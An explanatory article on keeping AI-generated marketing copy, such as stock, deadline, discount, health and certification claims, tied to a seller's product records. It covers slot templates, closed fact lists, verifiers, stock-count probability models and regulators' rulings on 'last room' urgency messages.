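# Grounding scarcity, price and efficacy statements in verified product data when AI writes marketing copy

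## Product copy, optimisers and grounded statements

Product copy is the text a seller uses to present a product, such as the title and description on a shop's page, the headline of a search ad or a notification on a customer's phone. Shops and advertising platforms use language models to write this text, usually in many versions, and keep the versions that sell best. Some of the text is praise, and some makes factual statements about how many units remain, when an offer ends, what the price used to be or what a mineral does in the body. Grounding ties the factual statements to the seller's stored data, so that the words "only 14 left" appear only while the stock system counts 14 units.

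The copy generator is the language model or system that writes the marketing copy. The product record is the seller's stored data on a product's stock, price, offer dates, composition and certificates. An optimiser is any process that uses a measure of success to select copy or train the copy generator. The usual measures are click-through rate (CTR) and conversion. CTR is the share of an advertisement's displays that lead to a click. Conversion is the action the seller wants from the reader, usually a purchase.

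### From product record to advertisement

*Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) sorts about a decade of research into three approaches. Template systems insert a keyword into a sentence written by a person. Extractive systems copy sentences from the landing page, the web page a reader reaches after clicking. Both of these older approaches leave little room for invention. Abstractive systems compose new sentences, as today's language models do, and can add information that wasn't in the input. In 2022, Wei and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, found such additions in roughly 5 to 10% of generated texts, using much weaker models than today's.

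*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback cycle for generating product titles on a large shopping platform. Most of the team works at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group. A language model receives the stored information on an item and one example of a strong advertisement, then writes a title in the style of that example. Using different examples produces several titles for the same item. The platform shows these and the human-written title to shoppers with equal probability and counts the clicks. Every generated title with a higher click-through rate (CTR) than the human-written one becomes training data for the model.

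A preliminary trial by the same team, run over two weeks and a million items, helps explain why such systems generate so many candidates. Most of the generated titles were worse than the human one, and the share of winners among them fell as the number of candidates per item rose, but the share of items with at least one winning title increased.

Advertising platforms run similar cycles on other inputs. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Text Generation tool, which offers rewrites of a sentence the advertiser has written. The advertiser can run up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best. According to Google's *About responsive search ads*, an advertiser supplies up to 15 headlines and 4 descriptions, and Google tests combinations of them. Three headlines and two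 descriptions from that stock can be arranged in 32,760 ways, and the advertiser is responsible for making sure that every arrangement makes sense and is lawful. Google also writes headlines and descriptions itself, and its *Text customization frequently asked questions* explains that the system removes those that perform poorly.

At these volumes, people can't read all the copy. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an online retailer where one or two employees used to write a few dozen push messages a month. On one day of an experiment in December 2023, the comparison group received about 2,000 distinct messages by human writers, while the generator produced nearly 2.7 million variants for part of the other group. Reading each variant once, at five seconds apiece, would take about 3,750 hours. Checking every message against the facts therefore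 requires a program, and the program needs data to check against.

### Three forms of optimiser

An A/B test splits readers at random into groups, shows each group a different version of a text and compares the results. Because chance decides who sees which version, any difference larger than the noise must come from the text. Fang and colleagues ran such a test on product descriptions, with about 4.8 million consumers viewing some 45,000 products. Half of the consumers saw the existing description, if there was one, and the other half saw a generated description as well. The researchers compared spending, conversion, returns and ratings. A false sentence would show up in those figures only if buyers noticed it and minded enough to return the product or rate it lower.

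A bandit algorithm shifts traffic towards the better-performing versions of a text while a test is still running, whereas an ordinary A/B test keeps sending readers to the weaker version until it ends. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people in three batches. In the first batch, every version got an equal share. After that, each version's share equalled the probability, given the data so far, that it was the best of the 50. This rule is called Thompson sampling. Suppose there were only two versions, each sent to 1,000 people, and 50 opened version A while 65 opened version B. With no prior assumption about opening rates, the probability that B is better is about 92%, so B goes to about 92% of the next batch.

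The candidates in that experiment came from ten human writers' versions and a language model. A second model, trained on past A/B tests, ranked the generated versions, and people reviewed them before launch. The ranking was poor at identifying the single best email (its top choice finished 43rd of 50) but useful for deciding which versions to test. In their published prompts, Lee and colleagues ask the language model for alternatives that would do better on a named engagement measure. The prompts contain the existing text but no stock figure, price or other product data, so the filters and reviewers have to keep false claims out.

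Training on clicks changes the generator itself. Jiang and colleagues collected past advertisements that differed only in their text, with the same image and the same audience, and noted which of each pair had the higher CTR. From these pairs they built a reward model, a program that gives any text a score for its expected success. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. For an input *x* and an output *y*, the quantity they maximised was, on average:

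reward(*x*, *y*) − β × (distance from the starting model) − α × length(*y*)

The distance term keeps the model's writing habits close to what they were, and the length term discourages long texts. α and β are weights. Product facts enter only if the advertiser's original sentence contains them. Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for purchases because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal.

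In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator at Baidu with rewards for predicted purchases, factual correctness and avoiding exaggerated or misleading claims. They first defined quality as a minimum that every text must reach, then combined it with predicted purchases in a single score. This makes the training workable, but a text that would have failed the minimum may now come first if its predicted purchases are high enough, depending on the weights.

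A/B tests and bandits choose among finished texts, which somebody could have checked beforehand, but training affects everything the generator writes afterwards, including copy for products that no test covered. One possible result is "urgency inflation", Bhatnagar's (2026) term in *The Urgency Inflation Problem in AI-Generated Promotions* for copy that puts more pressure on the reader than the stock or the dates justify.

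### The magnesium record

Take an invented product, a pack of magnesium tablets in an online shop, with the following record.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sellable stock | 14 units |
| Rate of sale | 2 units a day |
| Incoming stock | 200 units, due in four days |
| Current price | €18 |
| Price before the reduction | €24 |
| Lowest price in the 30 days before the reduction | €19 |
| End of offer | Sunday, 23:59 |
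| Composition | 100 mg of magnesium per daily dose |
| Certificate | Vegan, valid to 31 March 2027 |
| Sales rank | Second in its category, in this shop |

Some of these fields matter mainly in combination. At two sales a day, 14 units last a week, and the delivery arrives after four days, when about six are left. If the delivery is on time, the tablets don't run out. The two older prices also matter mainly in combination, because €18 is €6 below one and €1 below the other.

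Shops already exchange much of this information in standard formats. Google's *Product data attributes* includes availability, the date of availability and certification. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things on web pages, has a certification field on *Class: Product* and an inventory field on *Class: Offer*, defined as the "current approximate inventory level". Because the level is approximate, a shop can fill in every field correctly by the standard and still hold a stock figure that is off by a few units. Google added fields for the start and end dates of a sale price to its guidance for shops in July 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google merchant listings support sale duration and product category*.

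### Grounded, true, substantiated, page-consistent

A statement is grounded if named fields of the product record entail it at the moment a reader sees it, meaning that if the fields are correct, the statement must be correct. A stock of 14 entails "only 14 left" and "fewer than 20 left". It does not entail "almost gone" unless the shop has set a number below which it allows those words.

The moment of display matters because records change. Two days after the generator wrote "only 14 left", the shop has sold four packs of the tablets and the record no longer supports the sentence. Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns* promises a review of generated text at least every 48 hours, so the count could be wrong by four before the next review.

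A grounded statement can be false, because the record can be wrong. If three of the 14 packs are lying crushed at the back of the shelf, the advertisement matches the stock system but misinforms readers. Researchers in this field often measure "faithfulness", by which Murakami and colleagues explicitly mean agreement with the input. The same limit applies to the listing generator in *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* (2025), which predicts a product's attributes from its photograph. Its test for invented content compares the text with those predictions, so if the system predicts "silk" for a cotton shirt, a description that calls the shirt silk could pass. A statement can also be true but ungrounded. The pack may well be made of recycled cardboard, but if the record has no field for packaging, a strict system will leave this out and the seller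 will lose a harmless selling point.

Substantiation is the evidence a seller must hold before making an objective claim. For the 100 mg of magnesium, it might be a laboratory analysis of the batch. The product record contains only the number, which an employee may have typed in from the label, and reproducing it accurately in generated copy adds no evidence. Copy can therefore be grounded in the record even when the seller has nothing to substantiate the claim. A seller can also have extensive evidence but no data field that a program could read.

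The weakest of these properties is agreement with the advertiser's own web page. Google describes its generated headlines as "grounded in your landing page content", a much looser use of the word than the one defined above. If the page still advertises a vegan certificate that lapsed last spring, a headline can repeat the outdated claim and still match its source. Google tells advertisers to keep their sites accurate because its AI relies heavily on them. It shows the generated lines only when it predicts they will perform better than the advertiser's own. The feature is on by default in Performance Max, a type of campaign that covers all of Google's advertising space, according to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*. In these campaigns, Google may also draw on the seller's product feed, which is closer to a record than a web page is, though the seller has to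 keep that accurate too.

### A sample advertisement

A generator with the magnesium record and an instruction to sell might produce this:

> Magnesium tablets: €18 instead of €24. Offer ends Sunday at 23:59. Only 14 left! Magnesium contributes to normal muscle function. Certified vegan. The best-seller in its category.

| Statement | Kind | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Only 14 left!" | Scarcity | Sellable stock at the moment of display |
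| "Offer ends Sunday at 23:59" | Deadline | End of offer |
| "€18 instead of €24" | Discount | Current price and price history |
| "Magnesium contributes to normal muscle function" | Health | Composition, plus an entry in an approved-claims list |
| "Certified vegan" | Certification | Certificate and its expiry date |
| "The best-seller in its category" | Superlative | Sales rank, with the category and shop it refers to |

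Read literally, four of the six statements agree with the record. The health statement cannot be checked against the record, which has no list of the claims a seller may make for a product, with the permitted meaning and conditions of use for each. The superlative is wrong because the tablets rank second.

Scarcity, discount and superlative claims describe the shop's current records, though a discount also depends on an earlier price and a sales rank depends on the period counted. These claims are the easiest to check because a program can compare them with stored figures at the moment of display, but they also go out of date the fastest.

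A seller who advertises a deadline promises that the offer will end then, but the date in the product record shows only the seller's current plan, which can change. If the copy says the €18 price ends at midnight on Sunday and the price is still €18 on Monday morning, the copy was misleading all week, even though every check against the record before the deadline would have passed it.

The health and certification statements rest on outside evidence. The shop can count its packs, but it cannot learn from its own data what magnesium does for muscles. That takes research, and stating the effect in an advertisement requires approval. For the certificate, the record holds a copy of another organisation's decision, which carries the date 31 March 2027. If the certifier withdraws the certificate before then, the field will still show "vegan" until someone at the shop updates it.

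## Ways to tie generated copy to a product record

To tie generated copy to its product record, a shop can insert the facts itself after the model has written the sentence, give the model a fixed list of facts to write from, or compare the finished text with the record. If the text doesn't match the record, the shop can discard it or return it to the model with an explanation. Working systems often combine these methods, but each can fail in a different way.

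### Slots filled at display

A slot is a placeholder for a value in the product record. The copy generator gets the names of the fields but not their contents, and writes a sentence such as "Only {stock} left at {price}". A program then checks that each name in braces matches a real field and that the model hasn't added any figures. Whenever a reader opens the page, code reads the record and fills the slots. For the magnesium tablets, this gives "Only 14 left at €18" today. In two days, after four more sales, it gives "Only 10 left at €18" without another call to the model.

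As long as the code reads the live record, the value on the page will match the field. The lookup is fast, and one sentence can serve thousands of products. It is tempting to conclude that slots are safe, but the guarantee covers only the value. Over the next four days, "Hurry, only {stock} left" would turn into these sentences:

| Moment | Stock | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 14 | "Hurry, only 14 left" |
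| In four days, just before the delivery | 6 | "Hurry, only 6 left" |
| Just after the delivery | 206 | "Hurry, only 206 left" |

Every number is correct, but the last sentence is absurd because the model generated "hurry" and "only" before the number was filled in. The first sentence is also doubtful, because the delivery is due before the tablets run out. To make the sentence safe, the shop has to attach a condition to those words, for example that stock is below 20 and no delivery is due before it runs out. The current record doesn't meet the second part of that condition, so the code leaves the sentence out.

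Words next to a slot can also change what the number means. For example, the template "{magnesium} mg in every tablet" becomes "100 mg in every tablet", but the record gives 100 mg per daily dose. If the daily dose is two tablets, each contains 50 mg.

When a model rewrites a listing, it can easily leave text outside the controlled fields unchanged. In *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce*, Negri, Martínez Gómez and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 2,000 product listings, changing the brand name and the treatment of one attribute in each. The model copied the line "Hurry, Stock is Strictly Limited for the Holiday Season" word for word from a listing for gardening gloves. The Amazon team was producing training data, so it had not asked the model to check stock. A shop that controls only the fields it has named would carry over stock claims in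 the same way.

Slots make copy somewhat less varied, though it is hard to tell by how much. Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, compared search advertisements that inserted the search keyword into a fixed sentence with advertisements that a model wrote for each keyword. In one experiment, the model-written advertisements had a click-through rate up to 9% higher. That figure is a poor estimate of the effect of slots alone, because each fixed sentence had to serve a whole category of products, whereas a model can write a different sentence around the slots for every product. Length is a minor practical problem, since headlines in these advertisements had to stay under 30 characters and a slot's length varies with its contents.

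### A closed list of facts

With a closed list, the copy generator may use only the facts or selling points it is given. For the magnesium tablets, the list might contain the price of €18, the content of 100 mg per daily dose, the vegan certificate and the product's second place in its shop category. The model could then write "Vegan magnesium tablets, 100 mg per daily dose" but not "gentle on the stomach".

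In *Stick to Facts*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe an early attempt to hold a model to a product's listed attributes, using a description generator they built with Alibaba. In a preliminary study, they found that 48% of the descriptions from a standard system of the time were unfaithful to those attributes. For example, given the keywords for a pair of blue, high-waisted ZARA jeans, a model might describe black, low-waisted jeans from UNIQLO.

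The generator built by Chan and colleagues first predicts what kind of word should come next, choosing from 36 categories such as brand and colour, and then gives extra weight to the seller's keywords of that kind. If it predicts a brand name, for example, the seller's keyword "ZARA" becomes more likely. Three people scored 100 descriptions for fidelity on a scale from 1 to 3, and the generator averaged 2.38, compared with 1.91 for the best earlier system. The method can still produce wrong words, and Chan and colleagues left full prevention to future work.

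A shop can now restrict a model to the product record through the prompt alone. In *Design Your Ad*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) told several models to write advertising texts for products on JD.com, a large Chinese shopping platform, using only words from the seller's selling points. Reviewers rejected a text if it contained a selling point that wasn't on the list, exaggerated, or read badly. In a test on 500 products, between 97.0% and 99.6% of the texts passed, depending on the model. Some rejections were for style, so by this standard at most 3% of any model's texts contained factual errors.

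Some generated texts were rejected for small departures from the product's list. One changed a sealant's "Resists Discoloration" to "Permanently Resists Discoloration", and another turned an eye-care mode into "Blue Light Protection". A third was rejected because it was little more than a copy of the list.

Instructing the model to use only words from a list doesn't guarantee that it will. A program can enforce the list by rejecting any text that contains other words, but permitted words can still form a false statement. If the list contains "14 in stock" and "100 mg per daily dose", the filter would accept "100 in stock". The shop can prevent this by letting the model choose only among complete, approved sentences. Each sentence is then as reliable as the check that approved it, but the model writes almost nothing itself.

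A closed list can also contain errors. Sellers usually write the selling points themselves, and *Auto prompting without training labels* (2025), on quality control in product catalogues, notes that sellers' descriptions often disagree with the structured fields for the same product. If a product is described as vegan but its ingredients field includes gelatine, a list drawn from the description will pass the error on to every advertisement. A closed list is fast because it needs no extra work when the copy is displayed, but its values are not updated after the copy is written. It therefore suits claims about a product's composition better than claims about stock levels.

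### Checking the finished text

A program can check the copy after it is generated, without restricting how the model writes. The simplest version extracts values from the text and compares them with the record. *Automatic Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a JD.com system that checked product words and numbers against dictionaries for each category and discarded texts that failed. The check was meant to catch errors such as a description that gave the iPhone 11 a folding camera. *Automatic Controllable Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes a later JD.com system that corrected the text instead. It used regular expressions, which are search patterns for text of a given form, such as a number followed by "mg". If a draft for the magnesium tablets contained "300 mg per daily dose", the program would replace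 300 with the record's value, 100.

Correction saves copy that a filter would throw away, but it can produce new errors. If the draft says "€18 instead of €36: half price!" and the program corrects €36 to €24, the copy still says "half price", although the reduction is only a quarter. If 14 items are left and the draft correctly says "fewer than 20 left", a program that changes every stock number to 14 will produce "fewer than 14 left", which is false. JD.com had people screen the copy afterwards in both systems.

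Patterns also miss facts that are worded in unexpected ways. Negri and colleagues point out that a listing may use "keeps you dry in rain" to mean "waterproof". They trained a small language model to extract attribute values from listings, and it got 60 to 69% of them right, even after a manual review accepted answers that differed only in form. Larger models may do better.

The alternative is a verifier, a model that checks whether the record entails the sentence. It can check claims such as "fewer than 20 left" or "keeps you dry in rain", which string comparison cannot. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) combines both methods to check shopping assistants' replies. A language model splits a reply into claims and labels each as an action, a number or an attribute. Rules compare the numbers with catalogue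 prices, stock and the shopping cart. Only attribute claims go to a second model, which classifies them as supported, embellished, contradicted or ungrounded.

The same division works for advertisements, which contain no actions but plenty of praise:

```
for each statement s in the copy:
    kind = classify(s)              # number, attribute or praise
    if kind is praise:
        pass s; go to next statement
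    field = look_up(record, s)      # at the moment of display
    if field is missing or expired:
        block the copy; stop
    if agrees(s, field):            # rule for numbers, verifier for attributes
        pass s; go to next statement
    if kind is number:
        t = s with its value replaced by the field
        if agrees(t, field):
            replace s with t; go to next statement
    block the copy; stop
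```

The rule for numbers has to understand "fewer than" and "more than", so that it passes "fewer than 20 left" without touching it. "Half price" counts as a statement of its own, and the program blocks it because there is no number to replace. Here is what happens to a draft with five statements:

| Statement | Kind | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only 20 left!" | Number | 14 units | Corrected to "Only 14 left!" |
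| "€18 a pack" | Number | €18 | Passed |
| "Certified vegan" | Attribute | Valid to 31 March 2027 | Passed |
| "Your muscles will thank you" | Praise | Not consulted | Passed |
| "Free shipping" | Attribute | No field | Copy blocked |

Classifying statements correctly matters as much as comparing them with the product record. "Your muscles will thank you" could be a health claim phrased as a compliment, and if the program classifies it as praise, no later step will test it. A stricter classifier will also block harmless compliments. The program also doesn't test what readers may infer from a statement, only its literal meaning.

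Comparing numbers takes almost no time. Calling a language model is slower, and automated marketing can require many calls. The online retailer in the experiment by Fang and colleagues generated nearly 2.7 million message variants, so checking six statements per message with one call each would take about 16 million calls. A shop can do most of this work in advance, but it has to repeat the stock and price comparisons when it shows the text.

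### How often the checks fail

Bing's DeepGen is a Microsoft system that writes search advertisements from an advertiser's web pages. Golobokov, Chai and colleagues (2022) found in *DeepGen* that their basic model added popular claims such as "Free Shipping" and "15% Discount" to advertisements for pages that mentioned neither. Human judges found that the landing page supported 91.1% of the model's texts and 92.7% of the advertisers' own, a difference within the margin of error.

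The team then compiled lists of risky phrases, brand names and web domains. If an advertisement contained a listed item, a program looked for support on the landing page. The effect depended on where they applied the check:

| Text | Supported by the landing page |
|---|---|
| By advertisers | 92.7% |
| By the model, no check | 91.1% |
| Check on the training data | 95.6% |
| Check on the output | 95.6% |
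| Check on both | 97.0% |

Cleaning the training data helped as much as filtering the output, probably because the model had learned from advertisers to make unsupported claims. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in property listings, where human estate agents included more unsupported details than a language model that tended to copy the facts it was given. The model seemed to lose this tendency after training on the agents' descriptions.

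DeepGen's output check removed about 15% of the generated advertisements. Text from other models and sentences copied from the page replaced them, so every page still had advertisements. Many of the removed texts were probably fine. Before the check, about 9 of every 100 texts lacked support. If the check removed 15 of them, and 4.4% of the other 85 (about 4) still lacked support, then it removed about 5 unsupported texts and about 10 supported ones. This estimate is rough because each rating has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

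Even with both checks, 3% of the advertisements contained something the landing page didn't support. At that rate, about 80,000 of 2.7 million messages would have the same problem. The phrase list came from errors that judges had already noticed, so it could miss new kinds of errors. The landing page can also be wrong, so a claim that matches it can still be false.

Later systems use language models as judges, but their published scores often don't measure false passes. Liu and colleagues combined a list of forbidden terms with a model that rates relevance and accuracy, and this system agreed with human reviewers 89.57% of the time. The reviewers had accepted 97.21% of 150,000 generated advertisements, so a program that accepted everything would agree with them more often on a set with the same acceptance rate. Overclaiming accounted for about 14% of the rejections, or 0.4% of all the advertisements.

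The reviewers weren't fully reliable either. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample, they found mistakes in 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections. At those rates, for every 1,000 advertisements, reviewers accepted about 972, of which 29 should have failed, and rejected 28, of which 20 deserved it. They therefore caught only about 20 of 49 bad advertisements. Most of the faults concerned relevance or style rather than truth, but a judge trained on such decisions will also learn to accept the kinds of faults the reviewers missed.

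Error rates depend heavily on the type of statement. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde found that two shopping assistants made errors about numbers at the same rate, but their error rates for product attributes differed by a factor of four. Attributes are also harder to judge. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, GPT-4o and human evaluators largely agreed on which systems were more faithful when the attributes left little room for interpretation, but their rankings diverged for attributes that allowed a looser match. A shop can therefore trust an automatic check of a price such as "€18" more than a check of a claim such as "easy to swallow".

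Strict checks can also block accurate advertisements. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a compact verifier that splits a text into single claims and flags the whole text if one of them clearly contradicts the source. Baidu's *Interactor* (2026) likewise fails an advertisement if one feature lacks identical or equivalent wording on the landing page. Under such a rule, a verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of true statements will block about 11% of advertisements that contain six statements, all true, if its errors are independent.

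A shop can measure its own false-pass rate by planting errors and counting how many get through. It could change the stock field from 14 to 9, leave "Only 14 left" in the text and run the check, then do the same for every other field. For attributes, Negri and colleagues' method would help because it can insert a single, subtle reference to a wrong value into an otherwise correct listing. Reviewers judged that 93% of these flawed listings matched what the team had intended.

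### Sending the reasons back

The shop can return a failed text to the copy generator with the verifier's reasons instead of discarding it. Suppose a draft calls the magnesium tablets "the best-seller in its category". The verifier marks these words and adds that the sales rank is 2. The copy generator then writes "second in sales in its category in our shop" or drops the claim, and the verifier checks the text again.

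For this to work, the verifier has to identify the fault precisely. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a reason and the exact words that lacked support. *FaithLens* (2025) presents a verifier that also explains which parts of a mixed claim are correct, so that a revision could keep them. These explanations help whoever fixes the text, but they don't necessarily make the verdict more accurate. When *FaithLens* tested other language models by asking them for an explanation before the answer, the models' scores hardly changed.

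The revision loop also needs a limit. *ShopGym* (2026), which generates test tasks for shopping agents, allows two rounds of revision and then blocks any task that still fails. If 15% of drafts failed at each attempt, a shop with the same limit would need an average of 1.17 drafts per advertisement and lose only 0.3% of its advertisements. In practice, both figures would probably be higher, because a product whose first draft fails is more likely to fail again. The prompt in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* asks only for the first unsupported passage, so an advertisement with three false statements would use up both revisions before the third was found.

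A revision can introduce new errors. When Negri and colleagues' model changed the signal gain of a Wi-Fi antenna from 18 to 24 dBi, it also lengthened the cable from 15 to 20 feet. In another case it turned a vanilla drink into a chocolate one and, without instructions, moved the origin from Madagascar to Switzerland. These extra changes did no harm in synthetic training data, but in a real listing the new cable length and origin would be false. Reviewers found major unintended changes in 4.2% of the 2,000 listings. The program therefore has to check the whole text after each revision, including statements that passed earlier.

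Even then, the loop guarantees no more than the verifier does. It can correct copy that a filter would have discarded, but it also gives a false claim up to three chances to pass instead of one. A revision can also pass by being vague. If the verifier rejects "only 20 left" because the stock is 14, the revision may say "almost gone", which contains no number to compare. The shop can avoid this by requiring a field for every statement about stock, and by blocking "almost gone" unless it has defined when those words apply.

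Each round of the loop takes another call to the generator and another to the verifier, so a shop will usually run it before anyone sees the advertisement. The approved stock count may be out of date by the time someone reads the ad, so the sentence about stock still needs a slot for the number and a condition for showing the words around it.

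## Scarcity statements and live stock data

A shop that uses the template "Only {stock} left" has to decide what {stock} counts. A reader who sees "Only 14 left" beside the magnesium tablets will probably think that this shop has 14 packs for sale now and that there won't be more for a while. Each part of that reading depends on different data fields.

| Part of the statement | Fields needed | How a correct number can mislead |
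|---|---|---|
| This product | Stock of each variant | 14 small packs are left, but also 300 large ones |
| In this shop | Stock in each warehouse and sales channel | A second warehouse holds another 500 packs |
| For sale | Packs on hand, minus damaged, sold and reserved packs | The count includes packs that nobody can buy |
| Now | Time of the last stock reading | The number dates from yesterday |
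| No more for a while | Incoming stock and its delivery date | 200 packs arrive in four days |

Stock on hand is everything on the shelf, sellable or not. Suppose the warehouse holds 20 packs of the tablets. Three belong to paid orders waiting for the courier, one is crushed and two are reserved for shoppers at the checkout. That leaves 14 sellable packs, the number in the record. A generator that read the stock-on-hand field would write "Only 20 left", and the shop might be unable to fill the last six orders.

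Stock counts need a separate rule for packs in shoppers' baskets. If the shop reserves a pack when someone adds it to a basket, the count falls before anyone has paid and rises again if the reservation expires. A shopper who adds two packs would then see "Only 12 left" and might mistake their own order for other people's demand. If the shop reserves nothing until payment, two shoppers can have the same last pack in their baskets.

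The choice of warehouse matters because a seller can make stock look scarce by dividing it. If the web shop holds 14 packs and is restocked every night from a back warehouse of 500, the page will always show a low count, even though the count is correct. A fair count includes every pack that could reach the buyer as quickly as one from the web shop.

### What "last room" refers to

Regulators have dealt with these questions mainly in hotel booking, where a site may offer only some of a hotel's rooms. According to Iceland's consumer agency, Neytendastofa (2019), Booking.com promised European consumer authorities in December 2019 that by 16 June 2020 it would make clear that "last room available!" refers only to the offer on its own platform. The hotel might still have rooms to sell by telephone or through another site.

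The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave booking sites until 1 September 2019 to comply with its principles. The CMA's *Being transparent with your customers* suggests the wording "Only X rooms left at this price on this site", which specifies the price as well as the seller.

A spot check after that deadline found that some messages were still misleading even though they specified "on our site". *Booking.com still misleading holidaymakers with '1 room left' claims* (2019), by the British consumer organisation Which?, reported that five of ten "only X room left on our site" messages were inaccurate. One message said a London hotel had only one room left, at £232, but the booking page offered 34 rooms, including ten of nearly the same kind for £226. The advertised room was a superior double with disability access, so a message about that room type could have been true and useful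 to a guest who needed it. Ten messages are too few to estimate how common the fault was. Booking.com replied that it had worked hard to implement its commitments.

In *The Competition Authority obliged Szallas.hu to make commitments favourable to consumers* (2020), the Hungarian Competition Authority (GVH) listed "There are only 2 rooms left on our site!" among messages that broke the law by creating a sense of urgency, even though the message specified that the count applied to the site. GVH objected to the psychological pressure, which a more precise count would not remove.

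The GVH had already fined Booking.com 2.5 billion forints in April 2020, partly for pressure selling. The Dutch regulator ACM later reported in *Booking and Expedia inform consumers more clearly about their offers* that Booking.com had carried out its European commitments and that there were "no more suggestions of artificial scarcity". But according to the GVH's *The company continued its illegal commercial practices* (2024), Booking.com had not complied with the Hungarian order and kept using messages such as "Similar cannot be booked" until 26 February 2024. Like "almost gone", that phrase contains no number to check. The GVH fined Booking.com another 382.5 million forints. The company waived its right to appeal but did not admit the infringements.

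### A true count and a false reason to hurry

"Only 14 left" is true, but 200 more packs are due before those run out, so a reader who waits until next week will almost certainly still be able to buy the tablets.

The UK CMA's *Urgency and price reduction claims* (2023) warns that "Only 5 left" may mislead if new stock is coming and the low count has no bearing on the reader's order. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Online claims that put unfair pressure on consumers*, says the CMA's advice applies to such claims "whether or not literally true". A check of the number alone would pass the claim, so the shop also has to check for incoming stock.

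A Poisson model can estimate the chance that the tablets will run out before the delivery arrives. It assumes that customers buy one pack at a time, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. At two sales a day, the average over four days is eight packs, and the chance of selling 14 or more is about 3%. If the delivery were delayed until the seventh day, the chance of running out first would rise to about 54%. A shop with unreliable suppliers should therefore use a realistic delivery date, even if the supplier has confirmed an earlier one.

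### How quickly a count goes out of date

The same model shows how long a stock message stays correct. If a product sells λ packs a day, the chance that it sells none in *t* days is e^(−λ*t*). The chance that the count has changed is therefore:

P(count wrong) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

At two sales a day, an average of half a pack sells in six hours, so the probability that the count is wrong is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

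A wrong count doesn't have to mean an empty shelf. If the page says "Only 3 left", the tablets sell out only when customers want at least three more packs. Over one day, with an average of two sales and no delivery, the chance is one minus the probabilities of zero, one and two sales:

P(sold out) = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2) ≈ 32%

| Time since "Only 3 left" was correct | Count wrong | Sold out |
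|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 hours | 39% | 1.4% |
| 1 day | 86% | 32% |
| 2 days | 98% | 76% |

Real sales are less regular. People buy more in the evening than at four in the morning, and some take several packs at once. The shop can replace the daily average with the rate for the current hour, but a multi-pack order can still use up the stock sooner than the table shows.

A shop often caches a finished web page for a while so it doesn't have to rebuild the page for each reader. To keep the chance of showing a wrong stock count at or below 5%, it can cache the count for at most −ln(0.95)/λ days, where λ is the average number of sales a day. This is about 74 minutes divided by λ, or 37 minutes for the magnesium tablets. For a product that sells 200 a day, the limit is 22 seconds, so the shop may as well read the stock each time the page loads. The 5% applies to the last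 reader before the page refreshes, and the average risk over all readers is about half that.

The size of the error also depends on what changed. After a sale, the page might show 14 when there are 13, which hardly matters. After a delivery, it could show 6 when there are 206. The shop should therefore clear the stored count whenever new stock arrives, however recent that count is. "Fewer than 20 left" stays true longer than an exact number because further sales can't make it false, though a delivery can. The shop also has to remove the phrase when stock reaches zero, because it would still be true but nobody could buy the product.

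The text of an e-mail doesn't change after the shop sends it, and some recipients open it days later. These late readers are more likely to find the product sold out if stock was low when the e-mail was sent. The e-mail also speeds up sales. If a campaign raises sales from two to 20 packs a day, a stock of three packs has about a 46% chance of selling out within three hours.

The simplest rule is to leave stock counts out of e-mails and show them on the linked page. A dated statement such as "14 left on Monday at 9:00" stays true, but it is of little use to someone who reads it on Wednesday. An image that loads the current count is better, provided the mail program doesn't fetch it before the reader opens the message.

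### A threshold in days

Many shops might allow "only" below a fixed number of units, such as 20. That number has no consistent meaning, because 14 packs can be a few days' supply of one product and several months' supply of another. Days of cover, the sellable stock divided by average daily sales, put products on the same scale. For three products with 14 units each and a delivery in four days, the Poisson model gives:

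| Sales per day | Days of cover | Chance of selling out before the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 140 | Practically none |
| 2 | 7 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 93% |

A threshold of 20 units would attach "only" to all three. A better rule allows the word only when there are fewer days of cover than days until the next delivery. For the magnesium tablets, stock would have to be below eight packs today, or below two on the day before the delivery. If sales stay at their average, the stock will remain six packs above the threshold until the delivery, so the message will never appear.

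A product with no delivery scheduled needs a fixed horizon instead, perhaps seven days. If the supplier can restock the product within two days of an order, the shop should use a two-day horizon, even before it places an order. National Law Review similarly argues, in a commentary on a CMA decision, that there is no actual shortage if the distribution system could promptly replenish low stock.

The scarcity message can itself change the rate of sale. If "Only 14 left" raised sales of the tablets from two to three a day, the chance of selling out within four days would rise from 3% to 32%, and the message would seem more justified than when the shop first showed it. The shop can avoid this by measuring the rate on days without the message.

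### Stock messages with no stock behind them

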